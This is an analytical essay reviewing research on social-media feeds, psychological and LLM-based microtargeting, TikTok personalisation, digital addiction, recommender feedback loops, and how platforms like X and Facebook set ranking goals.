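Researchers have found it easier to show that feeds change what people do than what they believe. On Facebook, Instagram and the copy of YouTube, people behaved differently but mostly kept their opinions. This is unsurprising because choosing whichever video comes first takes almost no effort, while people's opinions on gun control also depend on their families, friends and everything else they have read.

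Some feeds do change opinions, however. On X in 2023, the algorithm changed opinions almost as much as it changed engagement, and seeing more or fewer hostile posts for a week changed how people felt about the other party. In both cases, people saw content with a consistent slant for at least a week. The YouTube recommendations also had a slant, but people saw them for less than half an hour. This suggests that a feed needs both a slant and some time to change opinions, but that is only a guess because the experiments differ in many other ways.

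| Trial | Design | Effect on conduct | Effect on belief or feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 X users, seven weeks | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations, more conservative accounts followed | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no detectable change in partisanship or affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 X users, seven weeks | No significant change | None detected |
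| Guess and colleagues, algorithm off | Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 election | Substantially less time and activity | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, hostile posts moved for one week | Unclear, as the two versions differ | Feelings about the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | 9,386 users of three platforms, six months | Less than half a minute a day either way | Affective polarisation down 0.03 standard deviations |
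| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, one session on a copy of YouTube | Choices followed the slant, viewing time changed in some groups | Little or none |
| Chan and colleagues | 585 people, Reddit screenshots in varied order | About 40% lower odds of selection in the lower half | No detectable change in how people judged the posts |

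## Does fitting a message to a profile make it more persuasive?

Most of the feed trials changed what people saw without using a profile of each person, so they can't show what a profile adds. Research on persuasion comes closer to testing this. *Microtargeting* means fitting messages to individuals or small groups, and *psychological targeting* is microtargeting based on personality traits. Suppose the whetstone company writes one advertisement for sociable people and another for people who prefer a quiet evening at home, and Ana buys after seeing the one that fits her profile. The profile made a difference only if she would not have bought a whetstone after seeing the best single advertisement for everybody.

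### Personality-matched advertisements

The best-known evidence comes from real advertisements on Facebook. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes. They used a database that paired millions of users' Likes with their personality test scores to find the Likes most typical of each extreme of a trait. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts.

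The first campaign showed women a British beauty retailer's advertisements, some designed for introverts and some for extraverts. Women who saw advertisements that matched their profile were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other kind, though no more likely to click. Matching raised purchases from about 10 to about 15 for every 100,000 women.

The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, using openness, a trait that reflects how much someone prefers novelty to convention. People who saw the matching advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

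Both figures compare a matching advertisement with a mismatched one, which is a low bar. No sensible advertiser would deliberately show introverts the advertisement for extraverts. The published counts allow a fairer comparison:

| Product | Intended audience | Sales or installs per 100,000, intended audience | Sales or installs per 100,000, opposite audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
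| Beauty retailer | Extraverts | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | 956 | 537 |
| Crossword app | High openness | 478 | 415 |

Suppose the beauty retailer's audience is half introverts and half extraverts. Matching produces an average of 15.1 purchases per 100,000, while showing everyone the introverts' advertisement produces 13.6. The gain from the profile is then about 11%, not 54%. Even that gain depends on extraverts buying at a rate of 14.4 with their own advertisement and 11.4 with the introverts', a difference small enough to be due to chance. The crossword app gained nothing from matching, because the advertisement for people low in openness did at least as well as the other with both audiences, so the company could have shown it to everyone.

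The third campaign had a better baseline. It promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average, and compared the company's usual slogan, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. The calmer slogan raised installs from 0.32% to 0.37%, but it may have appealed more to people in general, not just to introverts. Further analyses by Matz and colleagues suggest that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

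In 2018, Eckles and colleagues raised a different problem. Facebook doesn't assign audiences at random. Its delivery system favours the people it predicts are most likely to respond to each advertisement, so two advertisements aimed at the same group of introverts may reach different people within it. A difference in sales could then come from who saw each advertisement rather than from its content. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers agreed that this could threaten the validity of such studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their results.

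The crossword campaign reached its audiences unevenly. The advertisement for people high in openness reached 29,277 of them and only 8,926 people low in openness. The advertisement for people low in openness also reached more people high in openness than low. This imbalance doesn't prove that the delivery system caused the difference in installs, but it makes the percentages, including the recalculated ones, hard to trust. If Eckles and colleagues are right, profiling still played a part, but it was Facebook's own profiling, which helped to find likely buyers without making the message more persuasive to them.

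### What Cambridge Analytica did with its profiles

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American campaigns, made psychological targeting notorious. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, seized the firm's computers and described its methods in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, but it also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in total by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used Likes to predict personality traits, and his company sold data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica's parent firm, SCL. SCL matched this data to voter files and consumer data by name, date of birth and location. It then calculated further scores, such as how partisan each person was, and grouped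 similar people into possible audiences for advertisements.

The regulator found little new in the technology. SCL mostly used free, widely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought might be an exaggeration. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions.

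The regulator suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data went into which campaign. It ruled out the data's use in the Brexit referendum, because the data SCL received covered American voters. The investigation is good evidence that a firm profiled millions of people who had never opened the app. It didn't test whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, and staff doubts about the predictions are at most weak evidence that the advertisements changed no votes.

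### GPT-4 with and without personal data

Cambridge Analytica could sort voters into groups, but people had to write a message for each group, whereas a language model can write a new one for every voter.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Each of 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

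In the best-known result, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. This means that GPT-4 beat the human about 64% of the time in debates where one side was more persuasive than the other. The increase combines the effect of replacing the human with the effect of adding the data. Researchers still misread this result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and treats the benefit of personalisation as settled.

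Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the plausible range runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The original article called this difference statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (2026) changed the p-value to 0.07 and withdrew that conclusion. The data may well have helped GPT-4, perhaps by a lot, but the experiment was too small to tell. Human debaters did slightly worse with the data than without it, but that difference could also be due to chance.

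### Tailored messages against good generic ones

Larger experiments have mostly found little or no benefit. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used GPT-4 to write short messages on four political issues. Some people read a message fitted to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age and party. Others read either a message fitted to the wrong attributes or the most persuasive one GPT-4 could write without any information about the reader.

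Compared with a control group, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average, the untailored ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. Overall, the difference between tailored and untailored messages could be due to chance, but on two issues the tailored messages were clearly less persuasive. On sanctions against China, for instance, they moved opinion by 7.3 points, compared with 11.9 for the untailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't reliably make its messages more persuasive.

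Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument for a policy may work best on nearly everyone. Another explanation they give is that GPT-4 may write for a stereotype. If the prompt says that Ana is a 34-year-old nurse, GPT-4 might open with hospital funding, even if she is tired of hearing about hospitals.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran a similar comparison with about 3,700 people, on immigration and on politics in schools. GPT-4's messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, whether or not it had used the reader's background and views. The experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a small benefit from tailoring.

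It took a much larger study to find an effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They tried several methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model a person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. In the most elaborate, a second model trained on people's opinions, explanations and demographic details picked the reply most likely to persuade that person.

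| Change | Extra movement in opinion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |

Personalisation made conversations more persuasive by about 0.43 points on average, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no version of it added more than one point. An average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so using personal data increased the effect by roughly a twentieth.

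The other changes in the table seem to work largely by getting a model to make more factual claims, but those claims also became less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

This is the best available estimate of how much more persuasive a profile makes a political argument, because the study was randomised, very large and compared like with like. However, the newest models it tested date from early 2025, and current ones may make better use of the same information.

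### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what personalised messages are compared with. Wrongly personalised messages tend to do badly, so correctly personalised ones look more persuasive beside them than beside generic messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two experiments. Wrongly personalised messages did worse than generic ones in both, but correctly personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one. The paper's explanation is that the people writing messages in that experiment were addressing their own demographic group, which is easier than writing for several.

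The type of data may matter too. In a published exchange with Hackenburg and Margetts, Teeny and Matz argued that simple demographic facts were never likely to help much, and that psychological traits would do better. A 2024 study by Matz and others, described in *Tailored to you* (2026), gives this some support. ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles increased their willingness to pay or donate. But in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), people rated individual messages encouraging exercise no more highly when a model had used their personality scores, although seeing more of these messages was linked to a different overall impression.

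Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, age and race strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can actually obtain this information. Both sides have a point, but neither kind of data is much like X's profile of Ana, which mainly records what she has done. The debates and political experiments described earlier all gave their models survey answers. Matz and colleagues (2017) used real behaviour, but only one Like per person. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) builds profiles from people's past writing, but it uses them to predict whether a message will persuade someone, which doesn't show that a message based on the profile would be more persuasive.

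Choosing messages based on how people respond to them may be more promising. Hackenburg and Margetts describe earlier work by Tappin and colleagues, who found that microtargeting beat other strategies on some issues. According to Argyle and colleagues, that team tested messages in advance and used machine learning to choose those that worked best for particular groups. This is closer to how a feed operates than asking GPT-4 to guess what would persuade a nurse. A platform with millions of users could run such tests constantly, so the small effects in survey experiments may underestimate what it could achieve.

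Survey participants are also paid to read the message, whereas Ana can scroll past it. A profile might help catch her attention even if it does little to persuade her once she is reading. The Facebook campaigns give only mixed support for this, since matching increased clicks for the crossword app but not for the beauty retailer.

Finally, the experiments measure different things. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they donated. A message that people rate as persuasive may therefore fail to persuade them. Purchases and opinions are also hard to compare. The beauty campaign's 54% increase amounts to about five extra buyers per 100,000 people. A retailer can profit from that, since matching reduced the advertising cost of each sale, but five extra votes per 100,000 people would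 make little difference to a political campaign.

### Choosing for people and persuading them

These results suggest that a profile is more useful for choosing what to show someone than for deciding how to argue with them. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix would lose a noticeable share of its engagement if it stopped personalising, but nothing in the large political experiments suggests that replacing a tailored argument with a good generic one would cause a comparable loss. If a profile helps to sell Ana a whetstone, that is probably much more because it shows that she watches videos about knives than because it shows whether she is an extravert.

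Another part of the claim is that systems act on profiles instead of addressing persons. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A model in conversation can address a person by answering the objection they have just made, and conversation increased persuasiveness far more than any advance information did. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in conversations of six turns, so the benefit may depend on how the model argues.

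What someone tells a chatbot is also data, so the contrast is imperfect. If Ana explains why she distrusts a policy, the model can use her reasons in its next reply, and a company that stores the conversation can add them to its profile of her, whereas her profile on X does not include them.

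## How much of the behaviour comes from users' own choices?

If a profile mainly helps software choose what to show people, the software may just be finding what they already want. Ana likes cooking, so the feed shows her a knife video that she might otherwise have searched for. On this view, her behaviour comes from her tastes, and the feed only saves her some effort. In trials, switching or rearranging feeds has changed some behaviour, but the results don't rule out that feeds mostly serve what people want.

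### What TikTok's recommendations follow

TikTok's For You feed depends less than other feeds on whom a person follows. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used viewing records that 347 people had requested under the GDPR and donated. They analysed the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 people whose records were long enough.

They labelled a video "exploit" if it met any of seven conditions connecting it to something in that person's past, and "explore" if it met none. One condition was sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end. If Ana had just finished a video tagged "cooking", a knife video with the same tag would be labelled exploit.

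A little over half of the videos met at least one condition. Some of them would have done so by chance, because unrelated videos often share hashtags. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled videos between users, and 20% still counted as exploit. They concluded that TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos. (If one in five unrelated videos gets the exploit label by accident, an observed share of 50% implies a true share of about 38%.)

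The researchers estimate that at least half of what people saw did not come from their known interests. This is evidence against the idea that a feed only gives people more of what they have already chosen, though hashtags are a crude measure. A sourdough video would count as "explore" if it shared no hashtag with Ana's cooking videos, even if TikTok picked it because people like her had enjoyed it.

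The exploit label is also weaker evidence of choice than it seems, because one of its seven conditions is that the same creator appeared among the previous 50 videos, which can happen without the viewer doing anything. Vombatkere and colleagues name liking and following as the main drivers of personalisation, partly because the quarter of users with the most exploit videos had liked 14% of what they saw, compared with 3% for the quarter with the fewest. But liking is part of the definition of exploit, so someone who likes many videos would collect more exploit labels even from a random feed.

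These figures are best treated as historical. Mosnar and colleagues repeated Boeker and Urman's (2022) *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, an audit from the summer of 2021, and found that watching had overtaken following as the strongest influence. They also found that the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 10% similar in 2025, compared with 35% in the earlier audit.

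Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on the work, partly because earlier teams had published incomplete code. The link to the code for the donated-data study no longer worked. Mosnar's team found that about 36% of videos matched the interests they had assigned to their accounts, which is within the earlier range of 30% to 50%. But those interests included broad tags such as "food", "fun" and "love", so many of the matches may have nothing to do with personalisation.

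### Watching and wanting

Even if every video had matched Ana's past behaviour, she might not have wanted to watch them all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be right, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how much the guest has eaten.

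Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, while "system 1" reacts only to the item on the screen. After each item, system 1 carries on to the next with probability *p*, whatever system 2 would prefer. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected length of a visit and its expected net value to system 2 are:

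$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user sees while system 2 is still interested, and the second covers the items system 1 adds afterwards. If the value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose that *v* is 1.2 and *W* is 1 for Ana, and that a platform tries out four kinds of content:

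| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to stop | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 0.67 | 0.9 | 12 | 0 |
| Easy to stop, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.917 | 12 | 2.4 |

Moving from the first row to either of the last two makes Ana's visits 20% longer, but in one case she is better off and in the other she gets nothing from the app. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell which has happened. If it then makes the content slightly more moreish, Ana stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". The platform would have no warning, because her visits would have been getting longer until she quit.

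Moreish content isn't always bad in this model. If it is also more enjoyable, so that *v* rises by 0.4 for each unit of *p*, the value to Ana increases from 2 to 3 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Her visits are longest, at about 15 items, when *p* is about 0.84 and the value has fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but misreads what they want. If this is right, a platform with no advertisers could make the same mistake. But real platforms record much more than the length of a visit, and a survey or a "not interested" button might reveal some of the difference between engagement and what users want. The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a judgement that the mathematics cannot establish. Ana, for example, might be glad the next morning that she had stayed up watching. The model shows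 that engagement can differ from what users want, but not how often it does.

### Products that look better than they are

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a user who has a good idea of what an evening on the app will be like but can't always stop. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) instead describe a user who has no trouble stopping but is slow to learn that a product is bad.

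In the paper's model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products. Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The user can discover that a product is bad only by using it until something goes wrong. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that nothing goes wrong until the gloss wears off. One of the paper's examples is a mobile game that lets new players win early and makes its money later from in-game purchases.

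At any moment, the user pays a price equal to the probability she assigns to the product being good. The longer she goes without bad news, the more confident she becomes and the more she pays.

Without AI, the platform has no more information than the user. It offers the product she thinks is most likely to be good, and switches to the next one if she gets bad news. With AI, the platform can use the behaviour of similar people to work out which products are glossy for her. She doesn't realise that it has this information.

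Suppose that Ana can subscribe to one of two online cookery courses. She thinks each has a 60% chance of being good, so for either one she would pay 60% of what a good course is worth to her. The platform knows from its data on people like her that the second course is bad but starts with some impressive lessons. If she would notice within days and stop paying, the platform earns more by offering her the first course. If she would take years to notice, it earns more by offering the second, because she would keep paying for something worthless, and pay more as her confidence grew.

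Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. When gloss fades quickly enough, AI increases both the platform's profits and the benefit that users can expect. When it lasts long enough, AI still increases profits but leaves users worse off. In the second case, adding more products can make things worse, because each new product might be another glossy one. (This last result requires that there are already enough products and that users have little idea which are better.)

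The harm depends on users not understanding what the platform knows. If Ana understood, she could treat any unexpected offer as a warning, and the platform would gain nothing from its extra information. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that most people don't understand this, which they think is realistic. They also assume that the data reveals which products are glossy but doesn't directly reveal which of the others are good. This leaves out an obvious way AI could help users, by directly identifying good products.

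This model gives profiles a larger role than the two-self model, in which a platform could do harm by serving everybody the same moreish videos. Here the platform harms Ana by using what it has learned from people similar to her. She still agrees to every payment, so her free choice of a course wouldn't show that the platform had served her well.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Neither model estimates how much time people spend online against their own wishes. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

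To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments ended, the difference fell to 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes over the three after that. Using the apps less for a while seems to have made people want them less.

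To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it immediately. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. The group used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which would make little sense if they expected to stop using the apps when they meant to.

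The paper's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of the use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment directly measured 22 of those minutes, and the rest come from an economic model. The researchers first assumed that the limits had removed self-control problems entirely, a cautious assumption, since people could set generous limits. They then added the effect of habit. If overuse today makes people want to use the apps more tomorrow, removing it also reduces tomorrow's use, and these reductions build up until use settles at a lower level. The size of this extra effect depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds, though most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave a larger figure.

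People also differ widely around the 48-minute average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said they didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones.

The participants had volunteered after seeing advertisements on social media, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, and offering the feature without that guidance would probably have had less effect. In newer research, people gave up Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks and their well-being improved by about 0.05 standard deviations, but that doesn't measure self-control. The 31% estimate comes from 2020, before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms,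 and those feeds may well have made the problem worse.

This is good evidence against the idea that time spent on an app shows what people want. But about two-thirds of the use would remain if self-control problems disappeared. According to the brief, people can also use something more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. By its rough calculation, overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while a single platform gives them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

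The 31% doesn't measure the share of behaviour that algorithms cause. The experiment didn't change anybody's feed, and people can spend an hour longer than they intended on a web browser or a group chat that has no ranking at all. Algorithms also influence the other 69%. Ana might want to watch half an hour of cooking videos every evening, but software would still decide which ones she saw.

### Users who train the feed

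Users can do more than react to what a platform offers. If they know that an app is learning from them, they can change what they do to influence what it shows them next. Ana might scroll past a video she would enjoy about a celebrity's divorce because she doesn't want to see similar videos all week.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this. They built a music player and asked 750 participants to listen to songs on it in two sessions. In the first session, people behaved as they normally would. Before the second, the researchers gave each person one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned what people liked. They also told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, while the other half expected none.

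People who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. The researchers controlled which songs the player offered, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm. Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but those who expected recommendations behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests that many were trying to get better recommendations.

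In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on the platforms they normally used. Some ignored songs or posts they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too many like them. Others used private browsing, or kept separate accounts for different moods.

This is some of the best evidence that users influence profiling systems as well as being influenced by them. It also counts against Rouvroy's suggestion that people can't adjust to profiling because they can't see any norm behind it. The participants had a simple idea of what the algorithm was meant to learn, and adjusted their behaviour at once. Still, the experiment doesn't show that this works on a real platform, where nobody explains the rules so clearly. TikTok may not have registered some of the likes that Mosnar and colleagues' automated accounts gave on its website. They also cite an earlier audit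 in which TikTok's explanations for recommending a video sometimes referred to things the account had never done. A user who relied on those explanations could easily train the feed in the wrong way.

The result is also evidence of influence, because describing an algorithm differently changed what people did even though the songs stayed the same. A record of behaviour therefore depends partly on the system that collected it. Suppose Ana learns that X counts a copied link forty times as much as a like, and starts copying links to posts about bread. X's model would come to predict that she copies such links, but she would be doing it to influence the model, not to share the posts. If X changed the weights, she might stop, and the model's predictions about her would be wrong until it adjusted to her new behaviour.

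### When behaviour trains the system that shapes it

Users who do none of this still train the system. Their choices become data that changes the recommendations, which then affect what they choose next. Researchers call this a *feedback loop*. Most study it with simulations, because companies seldom share their data and the effects on a real platform may take years.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, based their simulation on purchase records that Amazon customers in the United States had shared with researchers. Each simulated shopper sometimes picks an item from a recommended list and sometimes chooses independently. The software regularly retrains the recommender on all purchases so far, including those it recommended. As shoppers relied more on recommendations, each bought a wider variety of items, but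 they often bought the same new ones, and purchases as a whole became concentrated on fewer items.

A follow-up simulation by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, partly reversed this result. It added music listening and tracked people's choices over two simulated years. At the end, people who relied more on recommendations still tended to have more varied habits, especially in music. But each person's choices became less varied over time, at every level of reliance on recommendations.

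The 2026 paper attributes this narrowing to the feedback loop. That seems doubtful, because how often simulated people followed recommendations ranged from always to never, and a recommender can't narrow the choices of people who ignore it. Some narrowing is built into the simulation, because when people in it choose independently, 40% of their options come from their own past favourites and another 40% from popular ones.

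The measure of variety, the Gini coefficient, may also exaggerate it. The coefficient is 0 if someone has bought every item in their history equally often and gets closer to 1 as a few items dominate. Suppose Ana buys coffee, rice and soap once each in January, which gives a coefficient of 0. By December, she has bought coffee twelve times, rice six times and soap three times, and the coefficient is 0.29. If the coefficient covers her whole history, it can rise because the history is longer, even if her tastes haven't changed.

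The effect on purchases as a whole is easier to attribute to the recommender, because it depends on how often people follow the recommendations. For one of the eight recommenders tested on the Amazon data, the coefficient for all purchases together rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. In one comparison with the same recommender, coffee purchases were 36% higher when people followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. The changes in music were much smaller. Neither simulation covers social feeds, where people also respond to one another.

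A feedback loop also makes it hard to say how much of someone's behaviour comes from their own choices. Suppose an app shows Ana equal numbers of cooking and gardening videos. She watches 60% of the cooking videos and 50% of the gardening ones, and these rates never change. Every night, the app sets the next day's mix of videos to match the mix she watched that day. After ten nights, cooking makes up about 86% of the videos it shows her and 88% of the videos she watches.

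If the app had never updated, cooking would make up 55% of what Ana watched. If it had updated but she had liked both subjects equally, the figure would have stayed at 50%. Her taste alone accounts for about 5 of the 38 percentage points by which cooking exceeds an even split, and the updating alone accounts for none. The other 33 points or so arose only because the app kept amplifying her slight preference. They could be attributed to Ana, because the app only followed her choices, or to the app, because she never asked for a feed about cooking.

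Real feeds are more complicated than this. Ana's tastes might change as she watches, and she might follow new cooking accounts, as people in the X trial followed new political ones. She might also notice the drift and start skipping knife videos to stop it, in which case she and the system would be responding to each other. A researcher could still get a clear answer about what would happen if the updating stopped, and another about what would happen if her tastes were different. But the two effects needn't add up to 100%, so there may be no single percentage of her behaviour that is her own.

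## Do people or AI systems set the goals?

Ana's taste and the app's updating together filled her feed with cooking videos. But somebody had already decided that the app should match what she watched rather than, say, what she told it she wanted. *Direction*, the third part of the claim, concerns such decisions. It is hard to assess when people talk about "the algorithm" as one thing, because a post reaches Ana through at least four levels of decision.

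### Four levels of decision

Suppose X really did show Ana the post about overpaid nurses above her cousin's cake, as in the first version of that example.

| Level | Decision in this case | Who or what decides | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business aim | X should get people talking, and earn money from advertisements and subscriptions | Owners and executives | Over months or years |
| Scoring weights | A predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like | Staff, in a settings file | Every few weeks or months |
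| Learned predictions | Ana has a 5% chance of replying to this post | Phoenix, from its training on users' behaviour | When the model retrains or Ana's record changes |
| Single placement | The post goes above the cake this evening | Software, with nobody looking | Whenever Ana loads a new feed |

People also make choices at the third level, since X's engineers decide which actions Phoenix predicts and what data it learns from. But nobody at X chose the 5%. At the fourth level, staff normally wouldn't know that the nurses post or Ana's feed existed.

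Each level limits the one below it but does not fully determine it. In the earlier example, cutting the weight for replies from 5 to 1 put the cake first, although the predictions stayed the same. The cake would also have come first under the original weights if Phoenix had predicted that Ana was unlikely to reply to a stranger.

AI systems clearly make the decisions at the bottom two levels, but this does not show that they are in charge, since a thermostat also controls when the heating switches on. That claim requires some evidence that they have taken over the top two levels as well.

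### Numbers that people chose

The best-documented decision about a weight is X's bonus of 15 for replies between people who follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes this as the only change that X's August release documents from start to finish.

Someone at X decided that conversation between mutual followers should count for more, but didn't choose which posts would benefit. The bonus depends on the chance of a reply that Phoenix predicts. If Phoenix predicts a 1% chance that Ana will reply to the cousin's cake post, the bonus adds 0.15 to the post's score. At a 0.1% chance for the cousin's photo of a car park, it adds only 0.015. The code is good evidence that people chose the size of the bonus, but not that friends then talked to each other more, which would be a stronger sign of control.

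X's engineers have also built several mechanisms and left them switched off. One would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for brand-new users, so that their feeds came almost entirely from accounts they follow. Another would score each post against the average of its batch. Software can't switch either of these on by getting better at predicting replies. At least one rule came from outside the company. A comment in the code above the filter for Brazil's elections quotes the statute that the filter implements.

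In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would have a new goal, "meaningful social interactions", and the company began to rank posts more by the comments and reactions it expected them to get. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021, an emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like. Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Staff reduced the weight of the angry reaction in 2018 and set it to zero in 2020.

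Managers at Facebook therefore chose the objective and later reversed part of it when they disliked the results. But they had wanted meaningful interaction and got a good deal of anger, which they don't seem to have intended. They took more than two years to remove the weight on anger.

### An audit of X's older code

Outsiders can seldom see decisions like these. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, published an audit that sought to determine how much outsiders can learn from X's public code. They examined the repository that X last updated in September 2025, before it released a rewritten system in January 2026 and expanded it in August. Their findings therefore describe the previous version of the feed that ranks Ana's posts today.

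The older repository has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer instead worked backwards. They first used X's public statements to list the parts worth inspecting, such as those involving Grok. They then started from the code that assembles the finished feed and checked that it really led to each part on the list. From there they followed every piece of information upstream until they found its origin or the trail left the published code. Finally, they put each component into one of four classes:

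| Class | What X published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | A filter that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in use | The 30 weights on predicted actions |
| III, interface only | The request to a model or service, but not how it answers | The ranking model |
| IV, opaque | Little more than a name | The list of "evergreen" content |

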